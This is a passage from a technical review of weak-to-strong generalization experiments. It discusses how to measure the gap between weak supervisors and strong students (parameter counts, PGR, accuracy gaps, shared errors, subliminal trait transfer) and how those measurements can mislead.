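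Results varied widely with the supervisor's training even when the parameter gap stayed the same. When the 7B Qwen student imitated ordinary answers from the 3B model before the 3B model's extra training, the student's average fell from 35.2 to 23.4, close to the 3B model's own 22.8. Imitating ordinary answers from the 3B model after that training gave the student an average of 35.9, and the full contrastive method gave 52.7.

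Using a supervisor from the other model family changed the student's score by only about one point, which is within the study's error margins. The Qwen student scored 51.7 with a 3B Llama supervisor and 52.7 with a Qwen one, and the Llama student scored 42.8 with a 3B Qwen supervisor and 41.6 with a Llama one. Models from the same family may also share more mistakes than models from different families, and parameter count doesn't measure this.

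### Total and active parameters

Many recent open models use a design called mixture of experts, which gives them two parameter counts. Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model has layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights that process a given token, which are the chosen experts and the parts that all tokens share.

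Mistral AI reports that Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion, or about 5%, are active for each token. The model uses four of its 128 experts for each token, or about 3%. The active share of parameters is higher partly because some weights are used for every token.

Which of two models is larger can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes a family that includes dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4 has more than eight times as many total parameters as the dense 14B model but less than half as many active ones. The largest Mistral 3 model has 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones, so it is 48 times the size of the 14B model by total parameters and about three times by active parameters.

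Compute should be calculated from the active parameter count, because experts that the router doesn't pick for a token do no computation on it. *UberWeb* uses active parameters in the formula for this reason. Capability is harder to estimate from either count. The unused experts still store what the model learned from other tokens, so a mixture-of-experts model can be more capable than expected from its active count, though it does much less computation per token than a dense model of its total size.

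Mistral Large 4 has about 20 times as many total parameters as active ones. Its preview page of 6 October 2026 lists 49 billion active parameters and 1.05 trillion in total, while Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the page for the general release on 5 November, lists 52 billion active and the same total. Experimenters using this model need to state which release they used and whether their parameter count is active or total.

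Mistral AI trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Its total parameter count stayed the same, so a capability gap measured in parameters wouldn't include the improvement.

EleutherAI's conversion also depends on whether GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, and OpenAI hasn't published the model's architecture or parameter count. If the assumed 2 trillion parameters were a total and only 400 billion were active, Llama 3 8B would have 1/50 of GPT-4's active parameters, and the conversion would use that ratio instead of 1/250. Squaring 1/50 gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ of GPT-4's compute, 25 times the original estimate.

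### What parameter count does well

Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can check its exact parameter count, without estimating hardware use or choosing a benchmark. Model names only approximate this count. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2.61 billion parameters, about 30% more than the 2 billion in its name.

Parameter count also orders models well within a family. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. In the table from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, MMLU and HumanEval scores both rise with each increase in size, even though the 72B model was trained on fewer tokens than the 32B model. The MMLU score rises from 39% to 77% across the family.

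Larger models score higher only on tests of suitable difficulty. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all score about 25% on MMLU, which is the score expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, scores rise from 27% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest.

If every model in a family trained on the same number of tokens, the parameter ratio between two models is also their compute ratio, so a graph of PGR against the logarithm of either one has the same shape. If the developer increased tokens in proportion to parameters, models are twice as far apart on the log compute axis, which halves the slope of any trend but doesn't change its direction. Across families, a trend can rise on one axis and fall on the other, because one model can have more parameters than another but less compute.

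## Task accuracy as the gap in image classification

Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment with image classifiers, where parameter count is a poor measure of the gap. The supervisor, AlexNet, dates from 2012 and has about 60 million parameters. One of the strong students uses ResNet-50, a newer network with less than half as many parameters, but it classifies images more accurately. When models differ this much in design and training, the simplest measure of the gap is the difference between their task scores.

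### The ImageNet experiment

The task comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A model's score is the share of test images for which its first choice is the correct category. Random guessing would score 0.1%, compared with 50% on the yes-or-no language tasks.

AlexNet learned the categories from ImageNet's training set of more than a million labelled images. The students use two networks that learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO: a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of small patches. Burns and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear probe on each, a single layer that converts the network's features into a choice of category. They trained the probes on 40,000 images labelled by AlexNet and tested them on another 10,000. For the strong ceilings, they trained the probes on correct labels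 instead.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy gap | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Student's gain over supervisor | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| PGR | about 58% | 41.5% |

The ResNet-50 student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, and the ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3. The student with the wider gap therefore had a larger gain but a lower PGR. Weak supervision would seem to work better for ResNet-50 if only PGR were reported, and better for ViT-B/8 if only the gain were reported.

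Besides their distance from AlexNet, the students also differ in training length. The ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 probe for five. The ceilings are specific to this experiment because the probes learned from only about 40 images per category. Ceiling probes trained on more correctly labeled images would probably score higher, which would widen both gaps and lower both PGRs without any change in the supervisor or the students.

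### How the gap affects PGR

Because the accuracy gap is PGR's denominator, plotting PGR against that gap puts the same quantity on both axes. Suppose a student always scores five points above its supervisor. Its PGR is 0.5 when the gap is 10 points, 0.25 when it is 20 and 0.125 when it is 40. The graph would show a steep decline even though the student's gain never changed.

PGR stays level only if the gain grows in proportion to the gap. Between the two ImageNet students, the gap grew by a factor of 2.6 and the gain by a factor of 1.9. If the gain had stayed at 4.1 points, PGR would have fallen from 58% to 22%. The ViT-B/8 student's larger gain offset a little over half of that fall.

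Plotting PGR against compute or parameters avoids having the accuracy gap on both axes. The gap is still PGR's denominator, though, and it usually grows as the student gets larger.

Raw gains have a problem of their own. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), which compares a model's progress on different kinds of problem, points out that a lower starting score leads to a larger gain in points for the same effort. It therefore divides the gain by the room left below 100%:

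share of headroom closed = gain / (100% − starting score)

Measured from AlexNet's score, the headroom to 100% accuracy is 43.4 points. The ResNet-50 student recovered 9% of it and the ViT-B/8 student 17.5%, so this measure ranks ViT-B/8 higher, as the raw gains do, while PGR ranks ResNet-50 higher. This measure doesn't need a strong ceiling, but it treats all the headroom as recoverable, even though the ViT-B/8 probe reached only 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

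### The standard error of PGR

With only 10,000 test images, some of the difference between the two PGRs could be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about half a percentage point for each of these scores.

PGR combines three such scores. One extra point for the student raises PGR by 1/gap. One extra point for the ceiling lowers it by PGR/gap, and one extra point for the supervisor lowers it by (1 − PGR)/gap. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the squares of these effects add up, which gives approximately

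SE(PGR) ≈ √[SE(student)² + PGR² × SE(ceiling)² + (1 − PGR)² × SE(supervisor)²] / gap

For the ResNet-50 student, the square root is 0.60 points, and dividing it by the gap of 7.1 points gives a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. For the ViT-B/8 student, the standard error is 0.59 divided by 18.3, or 3.2 percentage points. The accuracies are about equally precise for both students, but the ResNet-50 student's PGR is much less precise because its gap is narrower.

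The two PGRs are 16 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is √(8.4² + 3.2²), or 9.0 points. Accounting for the AlexNet score that both PGRs share reduces the standard error to 8.5 points. Either way, the difference is slightly less than two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in gains is much more certain, because the two students' accuracies are 3.5 points apart with a standard error of 0.7.

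Treating the errors as independent probably overstates the noise from the test images, because all the models were tested on the same images and an unusually hard set would lower every score. But the formula leaves out variation from training.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with five random splits of the images into training and test sets, which provides a check on both. PGR had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the splits, somewhat below the formula's 8.4. But the average PGR was 74%, 16 points higher than in the original experiment. The supervisor and ceiling scores were within half a point of the originals, so nearly all of the increase came from the student, whose accuracy must have been about 62.0% instead of 60.7%. The gap is so narrow that these 1.3 points of accuracy changed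 PGR by as much as the whole difference in PGR between the two original students.

The ViT-B/8 student also did better in their experiments than in the original, scoring 66.8% for a PGR of 61%, although its supervisors were slightly less accurate AlexNets with retrained final layers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports exceeding the original 64.2% for this pair while changing only how the probe learned from the weak labels. The training recipe clearly has a large effect on PGR, but the ViT-B/8 student had the lower PGR and the larger gain in both the original and the repeated experiments.

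That pattern doesn't hold for every pair of image models. Jeon and colleagues also averaged PGR over several classification tasks for four other pairs. With ResNet-18 as the supervisor, PGR was 20% for a small transformer student and 27% for a much larger one. With SqueezeNet as the supervisor, it was 14% for both students.

### Weaker supervisors for the same student

The gap can also widen if the student stays the same and the supervisor gets worse. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, an early follow-up to the OpenAI work, Liu and Alahi (2024) tested this on ImageNet by retraining AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps to get supervisors of different accuracy. Each supervisor labeled images for the same DINO transformer, whose strong ceiling was 74%. PGR was substantial for the most accurate supervisors and fell steadily as the supervisors got worse. Since AlexNet normally scores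 about 57%, even the narrowest gap was probably around 17 points.

Liu and Alahi take the decline as a reason to doubt that ordinary weak-to-strong training would work for superhuman models. How worrying it is depends on what happened to the students' gains. Take a supervisor at 54% whose student reaches 62%. The gap is 20 points, the gain is 8 and PGR is 0.4. Now replace the supervisor with one at 34%, which doubles the gap to 40 points. There are several ways for PGR to fall:

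| Student's score with the 34% supervisor | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 points | 0.4 |
| 46% | 12 points | 0.3 |
| 42% | 8 points | 0.2 |
| 38% | 4 points | 0.1 |

In the second row, the student gains 50% more than it did with the better supervisor, but PGR still falls. In the third row, the gain is unchanged, so PGR falls only because the denominator is larger. The last row is the only one where the student gains fewer points from weak supervision than before.

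A steady fall in PGR is compatible with any of the last three rows, so it doesn't alone show that the students gained less. Multiplying each PGR by its gap gives the gain, and plotting the gains alongside PGR would show how much of the decline was due to the denominator. The students' final accuracy falls in all three cases, which may matter more than PGR or the gain to anyone who wants to use the student.

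### Students that end up below their supervisors

Jeon and colleagues found many negative PGRs with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. They used AlexNet, trained on clean images, to label the corrupted ones. They then trained a DINO ResNet-50 student on these labels and tested it on images with the same corruption. They reported that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

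That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative for six kinds of corruption with the standard AlexNet as supervisor, and for 14 with AlexNets that had retrained final layers. The second version's results for fog also seem to contain an error. The student's average accuracy is slightly higher than its supervisor's (14.04% compared with 13.92%), but the PGR listed beside them is −2.75%. If the accuracies are right, the overall count should be 10.

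Corruption widened the accuracy gap, even though the two networks were the same throughout. With the standard AlexNet, the gap was 7.7 points on clean images and between 12 and 43 points on corrupted ones. A wider gap lowers PGR even if the student gains just as much. When the images had altered brightness or saturation, the student gained a little over six points, compared with roughly 5.7 on clean images, but PGR fell from 74% to 40% for brightness and 44% for saturation.

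For the other 17 kinds, the gain itself shrank or became a loss. Under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the gap was 33 points. A gain of 5.7 points would have given a PGR of 17%, but it was −1.8%. AlexNet labelled only about 4% of these images correctly, so the student had very little to learn from. The size of the gap doesn't predict these failures well. Altered contrast had the widest gap, 43 points, and a PGR of 2.7%, while glass blur had the lowest PGR, −9%, with a gap of only 20 points.

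The same study found similarly small gains when the shift occurred naturally, with AlexNet supervising the ViT-B/8 student. The student gained 3.0 points on wildlife photographs from new camera locations (a gap of 51 points) and 0.9 points on tissue scans from a new hospital (a gap of 31), and lost 0.5 points on satellite images from a different period (a gap of 34). On ordinary ImageNet, the same student had gained 11.9 points with a gap of 20. The same gain would have given PGRs of 23% to 38% on the three new tasks, but the reported PGRs were between −1% and 4%, so the larger gaps explain only part of the drop.

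A negative PGR is a poor measure of how much accuracy the student lost, because it also depends on the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With the retrained AlexNets, the largest loss was on glass blur, where accuracy fell from 9.6% to 7.8%. The gap there was 22 points, so PGR was −8%. In a text-classification experiment, Jeon and colleagues tested a method that combines labels from several supervisors, and PGR was −263%. The student lost 4.5 points, about two and a half times the loss on glass blur, but PGR was more than 30 times as far below zero because the gap was only 1.7 points. Reporting the loss in points avoids this problem.

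Runs with narrow gaps can have extreme PGRs, which complicates averaging over several runs. The average of the PGRs also needn't equal the PGR of the average scores. For the wildlife photographs, the average accuracies imply a PGR of 5.9%, but the reported average is 4.2%. Those supervisors' accuracy varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

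A strong model's accuracy can mean its score before or after fine-tuning, and the choice can change whether it scores above or below its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% and the strong model gets 60% before fine-tuning. After training on the supervisor's labels, the strong model gets 75%, and its strong ceiling is 80%. The strong model is then 10 points behind its supervisor if we use its score before fine-tuning, but 10 points ahead if we use its ceiling.

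PGR uses the ceiling, so the accuracy gap here is 10 points and PGR is 0.5. This choice is sensible because the supervisor has already been trained on the task, and comparing it with a strong model that hasn't would confuse a lack of ability with a lack of training. The student's score before fine-tuning is still worth reporting separately. Here the student improved by 15 points during fine-tuning but finished only 5 points ahead of its supervisor.

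The DINO students had no meaningful score before training, because a new linear probe can only guess. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, does have one, because it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as the strong student on DomainNet, which has 345 categories of object in six visual styles. CLIP's accuracy before training depends on the style and is relatively low for quick drawings, so the same model could start behind its supervisor on drawings and ahead of it on photographs.

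Li and colleagues found that with two common training methods, students often finished close to their weak supervisors. PGR is then about zero, so it doesn't distinguish students that started below their supervisors and improved from students that started above them and lost some of their ability, as some of OpenAI's chess models did.

### Correct labels and scores near 100%

Measuring the accuracy gap requires correct labels, and an experimenter who has a few could instead train the strong model on them directly, without the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a ratio for comparing the two options. It divides the excess risk of the strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels by the excess risk of the student, where excess risk is the error above the lowest achievable. The ratio does not use the strong ceiling, and a value below 1 means that training on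 the correct labels directly is the better choice.

Accuracy gaps also shrink near the top of Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve. A supervisor at 97% is only two points below a ceiling of 99%, but it makes three times as many mistakes, and on that curve the difference in capability is about the same as between 50% and 75%. PGR is also imprecise when the gap is this small. With 10,000 test images and a student at 98%, its standard error is 8.6 percentage points, even though each accuracy is more precise than in the ImageNet experiment. EleutherAI's four discarded datasets were a more extreme case.

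One remedy is to convert each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so equal differences in capability on a given test give equal differences in log odds, even near the top. The conversion barely changes the ImageNet comparison, where the wider gap is 2.8 times the narrower one in log odds and 2.6 times in percentage points. It matters most at scores like 99%, where a few wrong labels in the test set could account for much of the remaining error. Log odds still depend only on how many mistakes a supervisor makes, but supervisors with the same accuracy and different mistakes can produce very different students.

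## How shared training and shared errors distort a measured gap

Two supervisors with the same accuracy are equally far from a given student on the accuracy axis, even if they make completely different mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested how much the mistakes matter by replacing the supervisor's labels with artificial ones. For several language datasets, they took the correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They made several sets of labels this way, flipping one of the following in each:

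- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples that the strong ceiling model got right most confidently

PGR varied widely between these sets, although the labels' accuracy and the strong ceiling were the same. With randomly flipped labels, the students often kept improving throughout training, because nothing in an example's text predicts whether its label is wrong. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, the students quickly learned this simple rule and reproduced the errors. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and began copying its mistakes later.

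### Errors that a student can copy

In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could imitate its supervisor. They extracted numerical features of science questions from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 series. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used some of these features. Its student could use more of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. When trained instead on labels that were equally accurate but had been flipped at random, the students were much more accurate than the labels.

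The experimenters also randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student trained on these labels came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

On a yes-or-no task, the link between copying and PGR is simple arithmetic:

student's gain = supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects − supervisor's correct answers that the student gets wrong

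Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the strong ceiling is 85. A student that corrects 12 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes but gets 3 of the other 70 questions wrong gains 9 points, for a PGR of 0.6. If the mistakes are easier to copy and the student corrects only 5, with the same 3 errors, it gains 2 points and PGR falls to 0.13.

Burns and colleagues measured copying in their main experiments by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Under ordinary training, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some mistakes. If a supervisor with 70% accuracy agrees with its student on 80% of examples, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

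Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A plot of performance gap recovered (PGR) against the student's compute therefore reflects changes in how much the student copies its supervisor's errors, as well as changes in the capability gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when fine-tuning data is limited.

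They then made the weak model's answers trivial to copy by ending every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", to match the weak model's answer. The models and weak labels stayed the same, so the gap was unchanged in parameters, compute and supervisor accuracy. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although the loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

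Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why equal accuracy isn't enough. In their simplest case, the student can represent only some of the patterns in its supervisor's errors and filters out the rest:

student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

In two constructed cases, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For example, suppose the supervisor's error consists of two parts, 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. A student that can represent only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. These results hold for linear students, but fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear.

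### Shared pretraining data

Models in the same family are usually trained on much of the same text. If that text contains little about a subject or repeats a common misconception, a supervisor and student from that family may get the same questions wrong.

The accuracy gap doesn't show how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the supervisor gets 70 right and the strong ceiling model gets 80 right, a gap of ten points. If all the ceiling model's mistakes are also supervisor mistakes, the ceiling model correctly answers only 10 of the 30 questions the supervisor gets wrong. If they share no mistakes, it correctly answers all 30, and the supervisor correctly answers the 20 that the ceiling model gets wrong.

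Pretraining data can also make the student's ability easier to elicit. Base models learn from text in which people answer questions, correct each other and discuss the same topics as the test tasks. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model might instead acquire some of its abilities through reinforcement learning, without training on any examples of superhuman performance. Those abilities could be harder to elicit with weak labels, so the results of current experiments may be too optimistic.

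PGR doesn't correct for leakage. A strong model trained on correct labels might reach about the same ceiling whether its ability is easy or hard to elicit, but with weak labels it would do better if the ability is easy to elicit. Two students could then have the same ceiling and the same gap to their supervisor but different PGRs.

The ImageNet students had seen no category labels in pretraining and still outperformed AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on leakage. It is still unknown by how much leakage raises PGR on the language tasks.

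A future model trained on human text also gets practice predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. OpenAI's students had no comparable practice predicting the answers of small models. A superhuman student might therefore copy its human supervisors much more easily than those students could copy theirs. The experiment with the weak label in the prompt is an extreme version of this.

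### Measuring similarity between supervisor and student

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar supervisors and students were before weak-to-strong training. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

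similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On a yes-or-no task, two unrelated models with accuracies of 70% and 60% would both be right 42% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so their expected agreement is 54%. If they actually agree on 77% of the questions, their similarity is (0.77 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.5. For two models with accuracies of 90% and 80%, the expected agreement is 74%, so the same 77% agreement gives a similarity of only 0.12. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would.

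CAPA also uses the probabilities models give each answer. If one model gives "yes" 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers differ, but CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time. On questions with more than two options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, combining four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained the students with the confidence loss. They measured each student's gain over its own accuracy before weak supervision, so the gain isn't PGR. To get that starting accuracy, they trained a new classification layer on the base model.

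Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that supervisor and student know different things and the student learns from the difference.

But part of the correlation probably comes from the student's starting accuracy. A student that starts near chance will agree with its supervisor little more than chance predicts, and it also has a lot of room to improve. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened the correlation to −0.35 and cut the variance explained from 72% to 12%. The remaining relationship was statistically significant, but similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs on the same task. The 180 training runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations of similarity than to 180.

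Goel and colleagues also dropped three smaller supervisors after some students lost accuracy under them. These losses occurred on tasks where the supervisor was less accurate than the student had been at the start. The reported relationship therefore leaves out some of the weakest supervisors.

### What students learn from each kind of mistake

Goel and colleagues sorted the test examples by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling model got them right. Averaged over all pairs and tasks, the student answered correctly on

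- 97% of the examples that both got right
- 72% of those that only the ceiling model got right
- 42% of those that only the supervisor got right
- 12% of those that both got wrong

The last figure may be mostly due to chance, since training on a different random half of the data flipped about 11% of a model's predictions. The 42% suggests that students learn some things from their supervisors that they don't learn from correct labels.

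These rates give a rough idea of how much shared mistakes affect PGR. The table applies them to the earlier example, with a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling of 80%.

| | Both right | Only ceiling right | Only supervisor right | Both wrong | Student's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the ceiling's mistakes shared | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 77.7% | 0.77 |
| No mistakes shared | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 78.6% | 0.86 |

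Going from complete overlap to none raises PGR by only nine percentage points. The real effect could be larger, because the calculation assumes that students are no more likely to copy a related supervisor's mistakes than an unrelated one's.

That assumption can be checked against results for individual pairs. Three of the four supervisors come from the same families as the three students. The next table shows how often each student was right when its supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, with same-family pairs in bold. (The paper lists the Llama supervisor as 3B in one place and 1B in another, but the 1B model is among the supervisors it dropped.)

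| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | **71.0%** | 75.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.4% | **73.3%** | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0% | 77.2% | **73.4%** |

The average is 72.6% for the same-family pairs and 72.8% for the others. Each model counts equally in both averages, so an unusually good student or supervisor can't hide a difference. On examples that only the supervisor got right, the averages are 41.3% and 40.7%. In these experiments, students were no more likely to copy the mistakes of a supervisor from their own family than those of other supervisors. A shared family could still change how many examples fall into each group, which these rates don't measure.

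The accuracy scores also show how shared knowledge affects the ceiling. Students started at 75.1% on average. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 and the ceiling models 11.2, which implies a PGR of 46%. If the ceiling instead counts every example that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right, it rises to 14.1 points above the students' starting accuracy, and PGR falls to 33%. The less the two models' knowledge overlaps, the more the usual strong ceiling understates what a student could learn from both.

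### Shared errors across developers

Choosing a supervisor from another company doesn't make its errors independent of the student's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; if they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

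Their regression separates the effect of a shared developer from that of accuracy. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, both more than the 5.0 points added by the same increase in accuracy.

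If an experimenter keeps the student fixed and uses better supervisors, the gap narrows, but the models' wrong answers probably also become more alike, which makes it harder to separate the effect of gap size from that of shared errors. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

Language models make strongly correlated errors even when forecasting future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is inevitable, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so some of the difference could come from the questions.

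Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An experimenter relying on company names would have treated them as a cross-family pair.

### Traits that pass between related models

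A supervisor's output can also carry information unrelated to the task. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers acquires the preference. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and found that it largely required both models to share a base model.

Later experiments have found weaker transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The experiments used one training run per setting.

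Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tried to find out which part of being "the same model" matters. They used small base models, including several versions of Pythia-160M that differ in random starting weights, training data order or both. They counted how many students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did, and then measured how much that preference had increased.

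| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

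Transfer did not require any single shared property, but it was far stronger within the same model. In a separate comparison of OLMo models, sharing a training corpus mattered slightly more than sharing starting weights.

Most same-family pairs in weak-to-strong experiments resemble the different-size row, since networks of different sizes can't have identical starting weights. If these results carry over to larger models, subliminal learning should affect such pairs about as much as cross-family pairs. It matters more when supervisor and student begin as the same model. Two copies of one 7B model, for example, would have no size gap but would also share a base model. If the student in that pair gained more than a student with a smaller supervisor, the cause could be either the smaller size gap or the shared base model.

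The transfer of useful abilities may also depend on whether the teacher and student share an origin. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained students to match a teacher's predictions on text the students had written. When both models had the same origin, training on mathematics prompts also brought the student close to the teacher in science and coding. With a teacher of different origin, much less of the improvement spread beyond mathematics.

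One possible explanation is that models represent the same trait differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Shifting a model's activity in one of these directions helped it predict trait-biased text most reliably when it had written the text itself.

The strength of subliminal learning also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and found that the effect peaked at an intermediate number of added weights. It disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Still, an experimenter who compares a related pair trained with LoRA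 to an unrelated pair that was fully fine-tuned could mistake a difference in method for an effect of lineage.

All these studies used generated text or predictions over a whole vocabulary. In most weak-to-strong experiments, each label is a single probability for a yes-or-no question. Such labels carry much less information, and it is still unknown whether they can transmit unrelated traits.

### Separating lineage from gap size

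The most direct control is to pair every supervisor with every student across at least two families, as in the table of Gemma, Qwen and Llama pairs. The supervisors should also have the same accuracy on the task, which an experimenter can arrange by stopping the better ones' fine-tuning early. Otherwise, changing the supervisor's family may also change the gap. The cross-family comparison in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* matched its supervisors only by size.

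Pairs of supervisor and ceiling models with the same accuracies can still differ in how much their errors overlap. An experimenter could report how many examples both models got right, how many both got wrong, and how many only one got right. Pairs matched on these counts as well as accuracy would differ less in what the student can correct than pairs matched on accuracy alone.

For each pair, the experimenter can also train one student on the supervisor's labels and another on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate. The difference in PGR between the two students shows how much the supervisor's particular mistakes hurt the first one. If this difference is larger for related pairs than for unrelated pairs with the same gap, lineage is a likely cause.

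These checks require correct labels. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' and students' predictions are the same in both, but the correct answers differ. Training on one supervisor's labels increases squared error by 1 in the first case and reduces it by 3 in the second. Measuring how often a supervisor and student agree can't distinguish the two cases.

Models like the Pythia variants allow an even cleaner test, because they have the same size and training compute but different starting weights or data order. Training each of them on labels from the same weak supervisor would change the student's lineage without changing the gap in parameters or compute. Controlling for pretraining leakage takes more compute, because the student has to be pretrained again without the task-related text.

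## Separating size from training data in controlled pretraining runs

Researchers can separate the effects of size and training data by pretraining every model themselves, using one architecture and one collection of text, and changing one factor at a time. Two large studies have done this for distillation, in which a student learns to match another model's output probabilities.

In ordinary pretraining, the target is the next token in the text. For the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", the target puts all the probability on "mat". In distillation, the target is the teacher's prediction, which might be 40% "mat", 25% "sofa" and small shares for thousands of other tokens. The teacher can be weaker or stronger than the student.

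Both studies score models by cross-entropy loss on held-out text. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives that token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the same model has a perplexity of 10. Lower values are better for both measures.

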